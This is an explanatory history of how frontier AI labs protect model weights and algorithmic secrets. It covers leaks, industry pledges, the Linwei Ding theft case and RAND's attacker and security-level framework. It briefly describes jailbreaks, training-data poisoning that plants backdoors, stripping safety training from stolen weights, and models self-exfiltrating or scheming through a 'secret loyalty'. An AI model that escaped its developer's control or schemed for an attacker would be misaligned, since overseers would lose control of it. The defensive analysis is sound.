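# How the security of frontier AI labs became a public AI safety issue, 2023 to 2024

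## What a frontier lab has to protect, and why theft bears on safety

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Like any technology company, they practise information security, which means protecting systems and data from unauthorised access, change or theft. For years few outsiders took much interest in how well they did this, but that changed over five weeks in 2024. On 30 May the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published a study of how labs could protect their models from theft. On 4 June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, published his account of the dismissal and a series of essays on AI and national security. On 4 July the New York Times revealed that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and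 that the company had not told the public.

Such news makes shareholders worry about lost revenue, while people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, worry about what the thief will do with the model and how the robbed lab will behave afterwards. Both safety concerns depend on what the lab has that could be stolen.

### Model weights

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and passes these through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions are good, and the lab then saves the weights.

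Training a model produces its weights, which Aschenbrenner's essay series, Situational Awareness, calls "a large file on a computer". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file". RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the file doesn't have to assemble the data, chips and methods needed to reproduce the weights, only chips to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft.

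Exfiltration means copying protected data out of the systems that hold it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "self-exfiltration" for a model copying itself out of its provider's control, but the debate in 2024 was mostly about theft by people. Large model files are somewhat harder to steal. In 2022 Nova DasSarma, then responsible for security at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on socially useful careers, that a file of "a couple of gigabytes" might cost millions to produce. Two years later RAND assumed that model weights would take up terabytes, which are harder to move over a network without anyone noticing. This advantage may not last, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking weights more than sixteenfold with little loss if the compressed version doesn't have to run efficiently.

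Ordinary users don't have access to a model's weights. They send text to the lab's servers and get text back, which lets the lab control how the model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring that lets a developer cut off malicious users. The lab can also withdraw the model altogether. None of these controls are in the weights file. A thief can run it on his own machines, where nobody screens his requests, and nobody can recall the copy.

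Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen model keeps that training, but a thief can remove it with further training. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, said in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that whatever a lab did to make its model behave, thieves "can train that right out". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds fundamental limits to safeguarding open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights for download, and a stolen model is in much the same position. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data still gives some protection after a theft, because a model is harder to misuse for something it never learned. But developers make mistakes in choosing what to leave out and find the method hard to scale.

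### Algorithmic secrets

A lab's other main asset is its unpublished knowledge of how to build such models. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include architectures, ways of cleaning data, further training after the base model exists, and ways of running a model more cheaply. The insights a lab keeps to itself are its algorithmic secrets.

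Their worth shows in the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year that compounds to a factor of 2 to the power 12/8, or about 2.8, so a developer with this year's methods needs roughly a third of the computation that last year's methods would have required. Somebody who stole a full year of progress would nearly triple the effect of the chips he already had. (This is an average over the whole field and a poor guide to the value of any single secret.)

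Unlike weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers, methods are scattered across researchers' laptops, source code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. The same training recipe may exist in all of these at once, so someone could get it by hacking, stealing documents or chatting with a researcher at a conference. Experts at RAND's 2025 workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what the job requires. This slows research, because researchers normally make progress by talking to each other.

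Whether it is worse to lose weights or methods depends on the thief. A thief with a model's weights can use that model immediately. A stolen method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, can improve every model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build one. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have had an advantage in every model they trained afterwards. A criminal gang would presumably rather have the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might well prefer the methods.

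### Thieves and insiders

In the 2022 interview, DasSarma worried about attacks by individuals, cybercriminals and states. A state actor is an intelligence service or military, or a group working for one, and has the resources for attacks that others cannot carry out. She described one state's attack on iPhones, which an organisation could have avoided by not having phones. The attack required no click from the victim. The attackers built a working computer out of the logic of an image-compression format and used it to take over the phone.

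Most attacks don't need such clever methods. She thought the most effective one was to befriend any employee, whether in operations or research, get let into the building and plug in a USB stick. Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages. It includes disgruntled engineers and recruited spies, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn of staff who unintentionally reveal information in casual conversation. Their experts rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for attackers at all five of RAND's levels, including amateurs.

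### Three meanings of security

Arguments about "AI security" often conflate different problems. Information security, in the ordinary sense, means keeping out thieves and saboteurs. Stopping users from manipulating a model is a separate problem. A jailbreak, for instance, is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, perhaps by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model hasn't stolen its weights, which remain on the lab's servers, so the lab can still patch the weakness or close the account. A lab may be good at handling jailbreaks and bad at keeping out spies, or the reverse.

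RAND notes that labs always had a commercial reason to guard their models, and that the public has its own reason if models become dangerous enough. These reasons can justify very different amounts of spending, because a company has good reason to protect itself up to the value of what it stands to lose, while much of the damage from a stolen model could fall on people who never dealt with the company. Someone who cares about AI safety also need not take a national security view, which is about protecting one country, usually from others, because a reckless thief from their own country would be just as worrying.

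### From theft to harm

The most direct danger is that the thief misuses the model. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he was not worried about current models, but thought it plausible that within two years models would matter to national security, for example by helping someone develop biological weapons. Others doubted that guarding weights would achieve much. In a policy brief, researchers at Stanford and Princeton found only limited evidence that models with openly available weights add risk beyond closed models and existing technology. William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, thought it was "too late" to guard weights because capable models were already free to download. Clinton himself agreed that the open models of the time were not the main danger.

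Both sides can be right at different times, because the harm from a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than what the thief could have had anyway. If a free model is nearly as good, stealing one adds little. The sceptics' case was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 several developers had applied heightened safeguards, either because new models triggered early warnings or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

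Theft can also do harm without any misuse, by leaving the lab less time for safety work. Suppose a lab is a year ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend part of that year on testing, or on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), and still release first. If the rival steals the weights, the lab loses its lead, and the rival may overtake it during any further month spent on caution. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), warned that theft could destabilise a technology race in this way and lead to "dangerously hasty deployment". Aschenbrenner later made the lost lead central to the national security case in his essays.

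This argument needs more premises than the one about misuse. It assumes that the leading lab is more careful than the thief, that it will spend its lead on safety rather than on the next product, and that theft accounts for a good part of the rival's catching up. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, counted intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could acquire American labs' secrets, but called it a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft. Spying might even calm a race sometimes, since a government that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to hurry. Karnofsky's more modest point, that security need not be perfect to be useful, holds despite these doubts. If better defences delay a thief by some months, the lab may have a better system by the time he succeeds.

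An intruder who can read a lab's files may also be able to alter them, which makes sabotage a risk alongside theft. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model worse from attacks that make it serve the attacker, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Since the number of documents needed barely depends on the model's size, they become a smaller share of the training data as models grow. Restricting what leaves a lab's network can make large weight files harder to steal, but it doesn't keep malicious documents out, because training requires vast amounts of data to come in.

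In the worst form of sabotage, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "secret loyalty", a model schemes on the attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. They acknowledge that current models lack the abilities for this, and they think attacks that only degrade a model are unlikely for now. Because labs train on public text and code, a saboteur can often poison the data without breaking in anywhere, so better security at the lab solves only part of the problem.

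### A small audience before 2023

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which funded research on catastrophic risks, published their post in June 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. They wrote that people who had studied advanced AI for several years commonly saw theft as a danger. Hardly anyone was working on it. Open Philanthropy had been looking for one full-time security expert since February 2018, without success. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures managing large teams elsewhere, and the foundation was wary of showing a newcomer where its grantees were vulnerable.

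Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the whole field of catastrophic risk, including AI, had work for about 3 to 15 such people. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would pass 75. As a rough comparison, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 825 vacancies in March 2025, 91 of them in information security, though the board covers more than catastrophic risk.

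In 2022, AI lab security was still seen as an unusual subject. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed DasSarma for 80,000 Hours, introduced hers as a "somewhat unusual line of work". He suggested that there was no reliable way to stop an advanced, well-funded attacker from stealing data, and she answered that this was "kind of right". DasSarma agreed that this difficulty was a reason not to train models whose leak would be a disaster. But she said people find capable models alluring and build them anyway, so she preferred to work on tools that catch an attack while it is happening.

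80,000 Hours did not place information security among its top career recommendations until April 2023, when *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) still called it "a relatively niche field". AI labs had told 80,000 Hours staff that the jobs were important and hard to fill. Money and habits of thought were both obstacles. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Jarrah Bloomfield's career review for 80,000 Hours, one commenter recalled asking the security chief of a large technology company what AI start-ups should do about the harm a leaked model might cause the world, and said his recommendations included buying cyber insurance.

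## Leaked models, first pledges and a criminal case, March 2023 to March 2024

In March 2023, the weights of a Meta language model leaked, a month before 80,000 Hours made information security one of its top career recommendations. A second company's model leaked in January 2024. Between the two leaks, the White House and several labs made their first written promises about weights. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets. All of this was public before RAND published its study in May 2024.

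### Two leaks

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023. Researchers could apply for a copy of the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, CyberScoop reported. Government officials and members of civil society could also get access, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On Friday 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice called it the first time that a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

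The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. A torrent doesn't depend on a central server that a company could ask to have shut down. Even if a website deletes the link, anyone who has a copy of the file can start sharing it again. 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. Someone also filed a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, asking the company to add the torrent link.

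Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). His prediction is hard to check for LLaMA in particular, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, was less alarming and argued that earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm. It also pointed out that, after the leak, malicious people would use the file while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's terms. A Stanford team had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and was holding back its weights while it talked to Meta.

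In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. After that, the leaked model gave wrongdoers little they couldn't get legally, so the leak is poor evidence of how much harm a stolen frontier model would do. It is much better evidence that developers can't recover weights once they have leaked.

The leak also added to the debate about whether secrecy makes anyone safer. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told VentureBeat that "security usually comes from being open", because anyone can then look for flaws. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought models differ from ordinary open-source software in who gets hurt. A flaw in an operating system mostly harms the people who installed it, whereas a misused model is likely to harm people its user has chosen to target,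 for instance with a deepfake scam. Inspecting a model for flaws can't do much to stop a user who intends harm.

The second leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that some users guessed Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company often released models with little fanfare. On 31 January its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024). The copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight with less precision to make the file smaller. It was also watermarked, which may help a company work out whose copy leaked but doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

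Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and "distributed quite openly". It still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users, and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder. But since Mistral was already giving away a model of similar quality, the leak probably added little danger.

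Meta and Mistral had both sent weights to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. One of Mistral's recipients passed the weights on, and one of Meta's presumably did too. In October 2023, before the British government's AI safety summit, OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. Everyone else could only send requests to the models. This policy avoided the risk of outsiders leaking the weights, but OpenAI still had the harder problem of protecting them from intruders and its own staff.

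### The first written promises

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property and to give access only to people whose jobs required it. They also promised to set up a programme to detect insider threats, and to store and work with the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

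The commitments covered only future models that were more powerful overall than any already released, and only weights that the company had not chosen to publish. Meta could therefore sign them in the same week that it gave away Llama 2. The insider programme also only had to match the protection that each company gave its own most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could arguably keep the promise without protecting its weights any better.

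Anthropic went further in September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties its models' capabilities to the safeguards it says it will have in place. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities.

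Anthropic promised to secure the weights of ASL-3 models well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to be able to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised to pause training if a model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready. It left the ASL-4 requirements to write later, and has since rewritten the whole policy.

This promise was better than the White House one because it said whom the defences were meant to stop. It was still hard to check. The policy gave no figures for "unlikely" or for what a foreign intelligence service would consider a significant expense, and an outsider had no obvious way to test the claim.

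President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first of these rules that were legally binding on companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government. These are, roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model on the market was thought to have used. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

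Each company had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". It also had to report how it protected the training process and how its models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The order set no minimum standard for protecting the weights, so a company with weak defences could comply by describing them truthfully. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, removing the legal basis for the reporting duty after a little under fifteen months.

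OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI committed to hardening its security against exfiltration if a model reached "high" in any area, or if the company forecast that it would. These measures could include limiting access to a short list of named people. Unlike the White House commitments, the framework mentioned algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

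OpenAI rated each model before and after applying safety measures. The second rating determined whether it could release the model, and the first determined how well it had to guard the weights, which makes sense because a thief can remove the measures. The framework made OpenAI's own security team responsible for assessing and implementing the protection.

### What Anthropic's security chief said

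Jason Clinton had spent 11 years at Google and nine months at Anthropic when he spoke to VentureBeat in late 2023. He said people tended to assume that Anthropic guarded its model weights because they were valuable property. He was more concerned about proliferation, meaning that a powerful technology might reach someone malicious or irresponsible. He was giving a public safety reason for security, not a commercial one, as an executive of a company with roughly 300 employees and more than $7 billion from investors.

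Clinton said there were no AI security experts to hire, so he looked for strong security engineers who could learn fast, in a field where new chips and computing clusters kept making last month's knowledge obsolete. He also worried that attackers would soon find vulnerabilities much more easily. Within a year or two, he expected, companies that install software fixes monthly, on Microsoft's "Patch Tuesday", would have to do so every day. He also had to protect the weights without slowing down researchers who wanted to get their work out.

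An interim report by Sella Nevo's team at RAND listed about 40 ways to attack model weights. Soon afterward, Nevo told VentureBeat that the labs had thoughtful and capable people, but that the industry was "not on track" to protect weights against the attackers it would face in a few years.

Clinton didn't describe Anthropic's defences in the interview, understandably, since the details would also help an attacker. Readers therefore learned how seriously he took the problem but almost nothing about how well he was solving it. Anthropic had been more concrete in July, when it publicly recommended two-party control for frontier labs. Under this rule, an employee who needs access to the most sensitive systems has to get a colleague to approve it for a limited time. The rule is aimed largely at insiders, and the next public case involved an insider.

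### The engineer who copied Google's files

On 5 March 2024 a federal grand jury in California indicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and software engineer at Google, on four counts of theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested* put the number of stolen files at more than 500. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) raised the number of files to more than 1,000 and the theft counts to seven, and added seven counts of economic espionage.

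The trade secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train and run large models, not the weights of any model. They covered Google's TPUs (chips it designs for AI), its systems built on graphics processors, details of a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding wrote software for the data centres that used this technology, so he was authorised to see confidential information about them.

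According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal account on Google's cloud service. Google had data loss prevention software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but the Justice Department said that going through Notes and PDFs let him evade it. He continued the uploads from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

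Meanwhile, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI computing clusters. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. In a document from the same month, Zhisuan advertised experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

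On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, promised that he wasn't leaving, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days after signing it he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google cut off his access and searched his network history only around 29 December, when it learned of the investor conference. The search revealed the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

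Google also had an "impossible location" alarm, which went off if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Investigators now saw surveillance footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

The case took almost two more years to reach a jury. Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not legally trade secrets, because the law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to protect them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Prosecutors answered that the documents let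 him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, and identified 105 of them as trade secrets. According to the indictment, only staff whose jobs related to the subject could see the trade secrets. The two claims about access may both be true, since he also copied many other files. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of all seven counts, which required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. A large part of the problem with the case was that Ding had taken the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from that autumn and winter, when he cited national AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent programme.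 The judge wrote that even this evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property". In August, though, he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description is more worrying for lab security, because it means a company as well equipped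 as Google took 19 months to discover a feeble theft.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

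So the courts have found that an insider with commercial plans in China committed theft, but espionage for the Chinese state has so far not been proven. Most of this came out well after the summer of 2024. In March 2024 the public had only an indictment, which is an accusation, but it already described the use of Apple Notes and the year of uploads.

### How much security is enough?

Google probably did not break the letter of the White House commitments it had signed, which included a promise to detect insider threats. Ding's main uploads ended in May 2023, two months before Google signed, and the promise covered model weights, which he was not accused of taking. Google could also point to guards, cameras, badges, two-factor logins and logs of file transfers. To convict Ding of theft, the jury had to accept that these measures were reasonable. But the legal test is only whether the owner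 made a proper effort to keep a secret, not whether that effort would stop a determined thief. It could hardly be stricter, since a case of this kind normally reaches court because someone got past the owner's security.

The pledges of 2023 didn't provide the missing test of whether a lab's defences were adequate. The White House commitments compared a company only with its own existing practices, and OpenAI's own security team was to assess the company. Anthropic had at least named the attackers it meant to stop, but it hadn't said which defences would be enough to stop them. If two labs had reported under the executive order in 2024, one with two-party control and the other with better network monitoring, officials would have had no agreed way to tell which lab a criminal gang could steal from, or whether a foreign intelligence service could steal from both.

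## RAND's study of how to protect model weights

RAND also found that the labs' new safety frameworks lacked concrete plans for security. To fill this gap, its researchers graded attackers from 1 to 5, worked out how attackers at each grade might steal a model's weights, and described defences that would probably stop them.

The final report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, came out on 30 May 2024. It listed 38 methods of attack. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* had reported about 40 from the 2023 interim version. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), in a newsletter the same day, highlighted steps that labs could take immediately: let fewer people access the weights, set up insider threat programmes, and hire outside teams to simulate realistic attacks.

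### Experts and scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to the methods chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Of the 32, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The people RAND thanks by name include Jason Clinton of Anthropic. More than half of the experts worked or had worked at the organisations that the study was meant to help judge. They knew the labs' problems well, but they also had some interest in a test that their employers could pass. The resulting test was still not easy, since no lab could have reached the top level.

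The researchers also searched academic papers, company security reports, government documents and news stories for real attacks. They usually listed an attack vector, a route that an attacker can use to reach or remove data, only if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. They made exceptions for some AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and for a few methods that several experts said states had used, although no public evidence existed.

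The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Nevo's team sent tentative scores back for comment and held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The resulting scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not measurements or true averages.

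Each score is an estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security, allowing for the possibility that the attacker finds the attack too costly or risky to try. "Success" means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, so a score of 5 for tricking an employee out of a password doesn't mean that four out of five such attempts end with a stolen model.

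### Five grades of attacker

RAND's grades, called operational capacities, run from OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind a single operation, not a type of organisation, so an intelligence service may run an OC5 operation against one target and an OC4 operation against another.

| Grade | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
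| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, for a year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

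Money is only part of the difference between OC3 and OC4. A state can give its hackers legal cover and let them intercept communications, which a criminal gang can't buy. It can also reuse its tools. Security experts often judge a system by the cost of breaking into it, perhaps $500,000 for a way to take over the Chrome browser, but an agency that already has one pays very little to use it again. RAND says that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab can't assume that it is too unimportant to be a target.

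Insiders fit awkwardly into the scale. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, had no million-dollar budget or team of hackers, but he would belong in OC3 because he already had access. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the defences only partly overlap. Each OC3 score reflects whichever kind of attacker in the group is best at that attack, so probably no single OC3 attacker could match every score.

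### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND sorts the 38 attack vectors into nine categories, and the first four are mostly conventional hacking. Attackers can run unauthorised code by exploiting flaws in software, including old flaws that users have left unpatched. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix became available. Attackers can also steal passwords and keys, or undermine the system that checks them. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its machines. In the fourth category, attackers go around the main defences, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the data. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, far more than the weights of a large model would take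 up, through an access token with overly broad permissions.

The fifth category is specific to AI. It includes flaws in the software that labs use to build and run models, as well as attempts to recover a model through its answers. In model extraction, an attacker tries to calculate the weights from a very large number of answers. Researchers have recovered a small part of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary access. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers and never obtains the original weights. The experts rated extraction anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible, so its score is particularly unreliable.

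Much of the rest is traditional espionage and burglary. Spies can get data out of networks that have no internet connection, or pick up the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Attackers can enter a building by trickery or force. In 2007 robbers broke into a Chicago data centre for the fourth time in two years, and on the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021 soldiers entered data centres across the country. Attackers can also compromise a supplier, as when thieves reached the customer data of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

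The last category is human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a trained candidate in a job. RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to reveal who he works for, and can invent a cause that suits the employee. He might persuade an employee who wants AI to advance more slowly that helping him will slow it down, so strong convictions about AI safety don't protect an employee from recruitment and may make it easier.

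Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 attackers but 4 for OC3, so a lab has to guard against it well before it needs to defend against foreign states.

Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though a summary figure in the report gives the number as "about a dozen". They include planting job candidates, using investments or grants to gain leverage over a lab, and building deliberate flaws into widely used security products. A company that expects only criminals has little reason to prepare for these attacks, so a lab can be secure by ordinary commercial standards and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

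RAND thinks its list may understate the danger. Attackers keep inventing methods, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. This argument is reasonable, but the claims about OC5 are hard to test because the best evidence for them is secret.

### Why repeated attempts matter

RAND treats an attack as feasible if it scores above 1, and generally adds a defence at the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers score above 1. But a score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and a lab may face the same kind of attack many times.

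If an attack has a 5% chance of working and attackers try it 20 times independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 64%, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, the maximum for a score of 1, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the lab doesn't have the weakness that an attack needs, all 20 attempts will fail, and if the lab notices the third attempt, it may stop the remaining 17. The calculation still shows why a defender shouldn't take "likely infeasible" to mean safe. RAND gives the same warning in its guide to the scores, without the numbers.

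### Five levels of protection

RAND defines its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers they should stop. SL1 is for OC1 attackers, SL2 for OC2, and so on. For each level, the researchers wrote a benchmark, a list of the measures they considered the minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

At SL1, a company takes the basic precautions expected of any company. Its staff log in with two-factor authentication, its technicians install updates within weeks, and it encrypts the weights. These measures stop few attackers other than amateurs.

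At SL2, the company applies standard security practices thoroughly. It keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, tracks copies across its network, and logs every sensitive action. Staff confirm their logins with a physical key, which is much harder to phish than a code on a phone, and outside specialists test the defences. But the whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

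SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. The lab stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make copies of their own. Even authorised staff don't read the file directly but work through a restricted interface, for which RAND suggests three designs:

- They can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, for instance one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer.
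- They can run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out.
- They can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

All three designs make research less convenient. RAND acknowledges that none of them works with popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, because that software gives the user full access to the weights. Many people do this research to make models safer, so SL3 makes some safety work harder.

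The SL3 benchmark also limits how many people may have each kind of access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the output-limited server, 50 may work in the isolated room, and 20 may copy the weights. At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The lab checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. A US Defense Department study cited by RAND gives some support for this training. In almost 40% of the study's cases of convicted employees, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

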